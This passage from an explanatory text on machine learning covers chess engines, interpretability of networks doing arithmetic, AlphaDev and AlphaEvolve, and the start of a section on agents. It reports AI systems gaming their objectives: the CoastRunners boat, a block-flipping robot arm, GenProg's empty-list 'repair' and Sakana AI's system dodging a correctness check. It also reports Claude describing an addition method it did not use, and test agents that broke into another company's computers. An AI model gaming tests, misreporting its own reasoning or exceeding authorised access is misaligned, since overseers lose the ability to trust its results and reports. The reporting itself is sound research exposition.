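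Tord Romstad, one of the original developers of Stockfish, objected to the conditions of the first match in comments to Chess.com. Stockfish can spend more time on difficult moves, and a fixed minute per move made this ability useless. It also had too little memory for the number of processors it was using, and the version was a year old. The 2018 match addressed most of these objections. DeepMind gave Stockfish the settings from a computer chess championship it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won that match, as well as further matches DeepMind ran against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a library of prepared openings.

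AlphaZero's results against Stockfish were still open to objections. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero ran on ordinary cores and four of Google's specialised chips. Stockfish could not have used those chips, so there was no neutral way to equalise the hardware. DeepMind also ran the matches itself and never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat them. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, but the margin was narrower than those figures suggest, because it scored 57% when draws were counted as half a point.

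The best independent evidence that the method works comes from Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built from DeepMind's published description. In May 2019, it beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an independently run competition. The result does not show exactly how strong DeepMind's own program was.

### What later programs kept and dropped

Stockfish's developers responded by adopting part of the idea. In September 2020, they released a version that scored positions with a small neural network, using a design that Yu Nasu had devised for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network is fast because one move changes only a few of its inputs. If a sum in the network is 50, and moving a knight removes a contribution of 4 and adds one of 7, the program can update the sum to 53 without adding up the rest again. Its developers first trained it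 on scores that Stockfish had calculated by searching. According to the developers, the new version won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. In 2024, they removed the last of the hand-written scoring formula, so training now produces the scores, but people still write the search.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, describes DeepMind's MuZero, a program that looks ahead without using the rules of the game. It learned to predict only the consequences of a move that matter for choosing one, and searched through those predictions. It equalled AlphaZero at chess and also learned 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. In the board games, the rules still determined which moves were legal on the real board and who had won.

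Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess with no search during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. During a game, the network predicts a score for each legal move and plays the move with the highest score, without considering the opponent's possible replies.

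Against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. Because it judged every position afresh, it could shuffle pieces around in a completely won game when several moves would all win. When its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, let Stockfish choose among them. Samuel had similar trouble with two kings against one sixty-five years earlier.

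Strong play in this experiment still depended on search, because the network learned to approximate the results of searches that Stockfish had already run from the training positions. This moved the work of looking ahead from the game to the training, much as the ACAS X designers moved it to before take-off. But few positions in a new game exactly match a training position, so the network must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

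AlphaZero's knowledge remained in its parameters, where chess players could not use it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. When the network processes a position, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers. The researchers compared these numbers between lines of play that the search had chosen and lines it had rejected, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a possible concept.

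Many such patterns could be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of that kind. They also checked that the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players.

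Four leading grandmasters then worked through puzzles in three stages. They first solved positions unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first. The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the gain, and agreeing with AlphaZero is not quite the same as playing better. Still, the result fits Wiener's expectation that people can come to understand what a machine has learned, but only some time afterwards, as AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish seven years earlier.

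### The boat that never finished the race

In CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats, the score does not match the purpose of the game as closely as it does in chess, where the two are nearly the same. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round it. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI describe how researchers trained a program to play for points. The program found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after being hit. It steered the boat in circles there, timing each circuit to arrive just as the targets came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, but the program's scores were on average 20% higher than those of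 human players.

Some invented figures show how circling can score more than racing. Suppose a boat that races properly passes 25 targets worth 100 points each and finishes in 120 seconds, scoring 2,500 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 10 seconds, earning 300 points per circuit. In 120 seconds it completes 12 circuits and scores 3,600. Training makes actions that lead to more points more likely, and only targets earn points, so it favours circling in the lagoon over finishing the race.

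The boat program's behavior is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way the program's makers did not intend. They wanted it to race. A strategy can be surprising without being specification gaming. When AlphaZero gives up a piece for an advantage that no commentator expected, it still does what its makers wanted, because they were happy with any legal way of winning.

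Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected many other cases in DeepMind's *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Language-model agents also game their objectives, and have more varied ways to do so.

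Wiener described the problem in 1960, before anyone had an example as clear as the boat. He imagined a learning machine that would prepare for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what people wanted for their country, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles nobody will buy. He warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

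The boat's behavior in the lagoon was compatible with Samuel's view. The boat had no will of its own, and it circled because of the points people had put into the game. This explains where the fault lay, but someone still had to watch the boat to discover it.

Correcting the objective can be harder than it looks. In the invented race, a bonus of 1,000 points for finishing brings the proper racer to 3,500, still 100 points fewer than the boat circling in the lagoon. A bonus of 1,500 brings it to 4,000, which is enough to win if play always stops after 120 seconds. If the game allows three minutes, the circling boat reaches 5,400 and wins again. Clark and Amodei suggested relying less on hand-made scores, for example by first training a program to imitate people who play properly, or by having people judge its behaviour as it learns.

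## Networks trained to add, and the method found inside them

People watching the boat in CoastRunners could see what the program did, but not how its parameters produced each turn. Researchers have worked out how the parameters produce the behavior of a few small networks. The clearest example is a network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Nobody wrote its method, which uses waves and trigonometry and is very different from the addition taught in school. Researchers have since looked for similar methods in language models, but they can explain much less about how those models work.

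### From memorising to adding

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7 or that the symbols stand for quantities.

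There are 12,769 possible sums of this kind. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, so it had in effect memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking.

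### Waves that agree on the answer

The network starts by turning each number into an angle. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2. There is no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network stores each angle as the position of a point on a circle. If a clock hand has a length of 1, the cosine of its angle is the height of its tip above the centre, and the sine is the tip's distance to the right. Adding these coordinates for two hands does not add their angles, so the network combines them using two trigonometric identities:

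cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle of one step on the clock, 30 degrees. For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. A hand whose tip is 0.5 above the centre and 0.87 to the right points to 2.

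The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the answer with the highest score. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers spaced evenly around one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 for a reliable choice. The trained network avoids this problem by using five circles and adding up the scores. A step from one number to the next is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle. The five scores peak together only at the right answer, where they total 5 if all the circles count equally. The next number scores 0.71 on the first circle, but −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on the others, for a total of about −1.97.

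### Tests by removal

Nanda and colleagues found these waves by examining the network's parameters and intermediate numbers. A sum of five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores. But a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the error again.

| Change to the trained network | Effect on its error |
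|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five waves from the scores | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five waves from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each calculate one number) with simple wave formulas | Rises by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Block the ten signals that carry the waves to the scores | Becomes worse than if the network rated all 113 answers equally |

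The second result is especially convincing, since the network did better without the parts that the explanation leaves out.

Once they knew the method, the researchers could look for it at earlier stages of training. The network memorised its examples during about the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built up the waves until about pass 9,400, while its results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only in the next phase, as the memorised answers faded.

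Both memorising and the wave method get the training examples right, just as y = 3x and y = x + 4 both fit the single example x = 2, y = 6. The training program shrank every parameter slightly at each update. This technique, called weight decay, favoured the wave method because that method works with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. The researchers could remove the delay by supplying enough examples, but they could not predict when the jump would happen.

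### The same task, another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. These networks take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding angles. On a clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and so do 12 and 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 7 and the midpoint of the second lies towards 1, which is at the opposite end of a line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line. The network gets the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

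This method has a weakness that the first one lacks. On a clock, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 12, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the method can't tell the two sums apart. Networks that use the pizza method reduce such errors by combining several circles. One of them got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

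A network's design affects which method it learns. The clock method multiplies the two inputs, which a standard transformer can do through attention, the part that sets how much information passes from one place in the input to another. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which a network can calculate with its usual step of replacing negative results with zero. When researchers held a network's attention constant, it learned the pizza method. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which of the two methods it learned, and some networks learned more complicated methods that did not use circles. Someone who reads the training program and all the examples may therefore not know which method a network will learn.

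How different these methods are depends partly on how researchers describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind them. The choice of description can also determine whether people can understand a method at all. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a much messier method than those that add, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with mathematics suited to multiplication and found that they convert multiplication into addition.

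Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2) and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). Their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 3, which it can do on a circle.

### Addition in language models

A language model learns to add because some of the text it is trained to predict contains sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got about 80% right, Pythia got about 77%, and Llama 3.1 got 98%.

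The researchers found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One part of the representation rises steadily with the number, while others go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle for 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle for 10 gives the last digit. To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with a helix point from another sum. At best, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's own representation from that other sum and 3.1 for a fitted curve without circles.

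Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by a version of the clock method, but they could not find the step that combines two helix points into a third. They suspect this step uses the same trigonometric identities. They also note a rival view, from Nikankin and colleagues, that language models rely on a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, made of 30 million features, each of which is active only for certain kinds of text. They used it to trace how the model calculates 36 + 59, and found two paths that run in parallel:

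- One path works with rough sizes. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- The other works only with last digits. It looks up 6 and 9 in what amounts to a memorised addition table and finds that the sum ends in 5.

The model combines the two and answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. This is compatible with the helix, whose steadily rising part could supply the rough size and whose circle for 10 could supply the last digit.

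The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

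### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is how people learn to add at school. But the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carried the 1, and it learned to produce similar ones. Training also adjusted its parameters in whatever way made its sums more accurate. MYCIN could display the rule it was applying, but Claude generates its explanation as more text, so the explanation can describe a correct way to add that is not the one the model used.

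Researchers can also misread a model if they infer its method from the shape of its representations. Llama 3.1 represents the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it adds months using ordinary base-10 addition, not by moving around the circle as on a 12-hour clock. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

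### How much researchers can explain

The share of behaviour that researchers can explain falls quickly as models get larger and tasks more varied. Five waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores of the network that adds modulo 113. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying, though still partial, insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure different things, and none is an estimate of how much of a language model's overall behaviour people understand.

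The figure of a quarter is also a judgement by the people who developed the method. The AI company Goodfire followed largely the same procedure in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, and its best stand-in predicted tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, with 59% accuracy. A stand-in that is wrong so often can suggest how the original model works, but researchers have to confirm this in the original. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by tracing a model's own neurons. They found that this gave descriptions as compact as those from one common type of added feature.

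Two papers differ on how much of the difficulty of explaining a network comes from its size. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), finds that most detailed analyses still cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and are far from explaining planning or deception in the largest models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) attributes more of the difficulty to design. In models with one common form of attention, each of three tasks depended mainly on one or two attention heads, the units that carry out attention. In models with another form, the work was spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important ones changed between easy and hard inputs.

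There may also be no single correct explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites recent findings that several different sets of components can account for the same behaviour. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how language models do even arithmetic "remains open".

Much of the analysis is slow manual work, which language models might eventually take over. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents propose and test explanations for the parts of 84 small, mostly artificial circuits. The agents produced useful explanations, but they started from circuits that someone had already located.

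### Grown or built

In the essay *AI Is Not Software*, Manheim argues that people should stop thinking of trained models as software. Programmers decide what software should do, write instructions for it and check each part against what they intended. According to Manheim, a trained model is a huge set of numbers that an algorithm has "grown" from data, and nobody chose those numbers or has even looked at most of them. There is also no specification to check the model against. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, also describe such systems as grown.

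Several readers objected in the comments on the essay. One pointed out that the numbers are data, and that software still has to run to use them. Another thought AI was simply an unusual kind of software. A third, who agreed with Manheim, wrote that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry, which is true but seldom helps to explain what either of them does. Manheim replied that the question is whether the category is useful, since people who think of a model as software expect the wrong things of it. (Whether a model's parameters are a program in law is a separate question.)

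The work on addition supports Manheim's account of where a model's method comes from. A programmer who writes an addition routine knows what method it uses, whereas Nanda and colleagues wrote the training program and chose the examples but had to study the finished network to learn that it used trigonometry. Zhong and colleagues got different methods from almost the same design.

The same work counts against the stronger claim that nobody can know how a grown system operates. Researchers recovered the method of the modulo-113 network, wrote it down in a few lines of mathematics and made predictions that could have failed. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, reused a trained method much as programmers reuse code. They worked out how a small network added six-digit numbers, copied its parameters into a larger network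 and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

But Manheim's description is still mostly right in practice for the language models that people use every day. Nobody can yet read such a model's parameters and say in general what it will do, and the methods researchers have recovered are for simple tasks such as adding two-digit numbers.

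## Programs that search for better programs

The networks that learned to add store their method in their parameters, and researchers had to study them closely to identify it. Other systems produce a procedure as ordinary code. People can read, test and install this code like code written by a person, and it runs without the system that found it. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind. AlphaDev found shorter routines for sorting numbers, and AlphaEvolve has language models rewrite programs while an automatic test scores the results.

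### Sorting as a game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) turns writing a sorting routine into a one-player game. The player starts with an empty program, and each move adds one machine instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. After each move, the computer runs the unfinished program on test inputs and compares the output with the correctly sorted numbers. The reward depends on how correct and how short or fast the program is.

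AlphaDev plays this game with an extended version of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess from its own play. Instead of a chess position, its network receives the instructions chosen so far and the numbers those instructions have left in the processor and memory. People wrote the rules of the game, including which instructions are available and which moves are banned as pointless, such as two comparisons in a row. They gave AlphaDev no sorting routine to start from.

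Testing can prove that a sorting routine is correct if the routine only compares and moves numbers. Such a routine handles 7, 9, 4 the same way as 2, 3, 1, because only their relative order matters. Three numbers can be arranged in 13 ways, counting ties, so if it sorts all 13 correctly, it will sort any three numbers.

### The instruction that AlphaDev left out

A standard routine for three numbers, in places A, B and C, makes three comparisons:

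1. Compare B and C, and put the smaller number in B.
2. Compare A and C, and put the smaller number in A.
3. Compare A and B, and put the smaller number in A.

If the numbers are 7, 9 and 4, step 1 changes them to 7, 4, 9. Step 2 leaves them unchanged, and step 3 gives 4, 7, 9.

Steps 2 and 3 together find the smallest of the three numbers. But after step 1, the number in C is never smaller than the one in B, so the smallest of the three is the smaller of A and B. The standard code copies the result of step 2 into A's place before the last comparison. AlphaDev's routine still uses that result to find the middle number but omits the copy, which reduces the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

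Mankowitz and colleagues used brute force to prove that no program with fewer than 17 instructions from the set they used can sort three numbers. People can follow this proof without understanding AlphaDev's network. It covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, and the same approach is infeasible for four numbers.

### How much faster the routines are

AlphaDev saved more instructions on routines that accept lists of different lengths.

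| Numbers to sort | Instructions in the human-designed routine | Instructions in AlphaDev's routine |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

The human-designed routine for sorting up to four numbers counts them and then runs a separate routine for that many numbers. AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, inserts it in the right place among them.

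A program with fewer instructions is not always faster, especially if it has branches. The researchers therefore also trained AlphaDev on measured running times. The resulting routines for up to three, four and five numbers were 4–6% faster than the human-designed ones.

Engineers translated the routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers into C++, and the LLVM project added them to its standard C++ library. It was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Lists of five numbers sorted up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 sorted only about 1.7% faster. A program sorting a long list keeps splitting it into shorter ones and uses these routines only at the end, so most of its work is unchanged. Part of the gain came from avoiding branches in the code, as the older human-designed routines for fixed lengths already did.

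*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines inside merge sort, another common sorting method. The routines for six, seven and eight numbers gave consistent performance gains on lists of 10,000 to a million items, but the gains from the routines for three to five numbers shrank as the lists grew.

Other methods could find equally short routines. Mankowitz and colleagues tried a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. It failed to find the best routines when it started from an empty program. When it started from a good human-designed routine, it matched AlphaDev at sorting exactly three, four or five numbers and needed less computing. AlphaDev did better on routines with branches, even when the random search started from a human-designed one.

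Hand-written code can also run faster than AlphaDev's. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) timed a simple hand-written routine for sorting three numbers against AlphaDev's, which took about 6% longer. The hand-written routine compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Neri doesn't claim the routine is original and thinks someone had very likely written it before.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

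AlphaDev builds programs one machine instruction at a time, which limits it to short ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that changes programs of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Language models propose the changes, so the system can draw on what they have learned from existing code. In simplified form, it runs the following loop:

```
database = [starting program]              # people write this program
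repeat until the computing budget is spent:
    parent, examples = choose from database
    prompt = task + parent + examples + scores   # people write the task
    changes = language model's reply to prompt
    child = parent with changes applied
    scores = test(child)                   # people write the test
    add child and its scores to database
return the best program in database
```

People also wrote the loop. The starting program can be very crude, as long as it runs, and people mark which parts of it the models may change. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts as the main components Google provides, and does not include the test in that list.

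Suppose the task is to pack boxes into a van, and the test counts how many fit. The starting program loads them in the order they arrive and fits 40. A model writes a version that loads the largest first, which fits 46. In the next round, the prompt may include this program and its score, and a model may write a version that turns long boxes on their side. If that version fits only 43, the search is less likely to build on it.

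The database also keeps some programs that work differently from the current best one. If the loop only changed the best program, it could get stuck with one that no small change improves. Samuel had this problem with the weights in his checkers program. In 2025, AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many proposals and a slower one that produced fewer but better ones.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

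A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run neural networks. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

Strassen's method forms products that contribute to more than one entry of the answer. If the top row of the first matrix is 1, 2 and the right-hand column of the second is 6, 8, the top right entry of the answer is 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Strassen's method calculates this as (1 + 2) × 8 + 1 × (6 − 8) = 24 − 2. This also takes two multiplications, but the method reuses the 24 to calculate the top left entry and the −2 to calculate the bottom right one.

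Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's method reduces this to 49 by treating each matrix as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, with 7 multiplications at each level (7 × 7 = 49). AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

The language models changed a program that searches for such methods, and the changed program found this one. The program adjusts a table of numbers to reduce an error, much as training adjusted w. The table specifies what to add before each multiplication and how to combine the products afterwards. Fifteen rounds of changes turned a standard program of this kind into a much better one. People had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt, and one change added a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The test rounded the numbers before checking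 them, so the final method is exact, and anyone can confirm it with algebra.

Applying the method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks, increases the saving. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer. Some older methods for 4×4 matrices also take fewer than 49 multiplications, but Novikov and colleagues point out that these methods don't work on blocks. The methods in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019), for example, rely on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices.

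Other mathematicians soon improved the result. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two matrices being multiplied leaves the product unchanged, because the pair cancels out. Any such method can therefore be turned into others with the same number of multiplications, and the researchers found a variant of AlphaEvolve's method that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a more accurate version.

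Dumas and colleagues also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. The method does not speed up the multiplication of two small grids of ordinary numbers. The version with fractions, if read directly from its table, needs 1,216 additions and multiplications by fixed numbers as well as its 48 main multiplications. The researchers reduced this considerably, but the usual method needs only 48 additions. Replacing one multiplication with many additions can save time only when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add.

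AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched answers may already have been the best possible.

### Google's savings and the results of 2026

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own software. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a rule the system found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year. If this is right, the gain is equivalent to adding 7,000 machines for every million. AlphaEvolve also made one of the matrix calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%.

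Google DeepMind says the code's readability is an operational advantage, because engineers can understand the job-assignment rule, predict what it will do and correct it. The engineers therefore did not face the trade-off between accuracy and understanding that Karpathy described. AlphaEvolve relies on large neural networks to search for rules, but the finished rule runs without them.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further results:

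- A program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing led to 30% fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants.
- A network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.
- Google's database Spanner wrote 20% less data to storage for each request.
- The company FM Logistic made its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year.

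These are Google's own figures, and outsiders cannot check most of them. Google also has a commercial interest in them, because AlphaEvolve has been generally available to its cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). The mathematical results are much stronger evidence because anyone can check them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives the method some support. It describes an open-source system with a similar loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

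### A learning rule found by machine

Machines can also search for a better way to learn. In the example with one adjustable number, people chose to multiply the slope by 0.05 at each update. An outer loop could try other multipliers and compare the errors after one update. It would choose 0.125, which takes w from 1 directly to the right answer, 3.

This choice suits only the example used to find it. If x is 4 and y should be 12, the same rule moves w from 1 to 9, and the squared error rises from 64 to 576. A rule tuned on one task can fail badly on another, so researchers need many varied tasks to find one that works in general.

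Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for better learning rules on a large scale in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Some neural networks played video games, and another network acted as their learning rule. It received a record of the play and the rewards, and produced targets for the playing networks' outputs. The playing networks then adjusted their parameters to bring their outputs closer to those targets.

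The outer loop adjusted the rule's parameters so that the networks learning from it earned more reward. People assigned no meaning to some of the playing networks' outputs, so the rule could determine what those outputs should predict. The resulting rule outperformed existing human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also outperformed several leading human-designed rules on other tasks that were not used in the search.

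People set the goal, which was reward in the games, and wrote the outer loop. The rule was fixed once the search ended, and researchers could then use it to train new networks. Unlike what AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve produced, the rule is a neural network. An engineer can work out what "multiply the slope by 0.05 and subtract" will do by reading it, but has to run experiments to find out what this rule responds to.

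### Tests that programs can cheat

All these searches need an automatic way to tell good results from bad ones. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks that require manual experiments. A computer can count multiplications or measure running time thousands of times a day, but it cannot automatically measure whether a drug helps patients.

If the test is weak, the search may find a program that passes it without doing the job, which is a form of specification gaming. This happened with GenProg, a system that Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built to repair faulty programs. Like AlphaEvolve, GenProg repeatedly changed programs and kept those that scored well, but it did not use a language model to change them. In one experiment, it had to repair a sorting program, and the test checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced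 a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained no numbers out of order.

AlphaDev's test would have rejected the empty list because it compared the output with the expected numbers. But AlphaDev was also rewarded for short programs, and few programs are shorter than one that returns nothing. Combined with GenProg's test, that reward would have pushed the search even more strongly toward the empty list.

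Search systems that use language models can also exploit flaws in how programs are tested. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with an evolutionary search to speed up code for graphics processors, and claimed very large gains. Outside users soon found that some of the code was no faster. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the evaluation code used memory, which in some cases let programs avoid the check for correct answers.

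Engineers can sometimes use stronger checks. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips, Google required verification that the new circuit still did the same job. Checks on ordinary code are often less complete. When AlphaDev worked on a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format, its test used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Passing that test does not prove that the routine is right for every input, unlike the test of all 13 arrangements for sorting three numbers.

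Writing a good test can take much longer than setting up the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

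## Language-model agents that choose their own steps

AlphaEvolve's language models propose changes to a program, and a loop that people wrote determines what happens to each proposal. In a language-model agent, the model's output also determines what happens next. A user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "make this test pass". The model then chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops. Because nobody writes the steps beforehand, agents can finish jobs that a fixed script could not, but they sometimes take steps that nobody authorised. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

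### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes two ways of using a language model inside a larger program. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" determine when the program calls the model and what it does with the reply. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses which tools to use.

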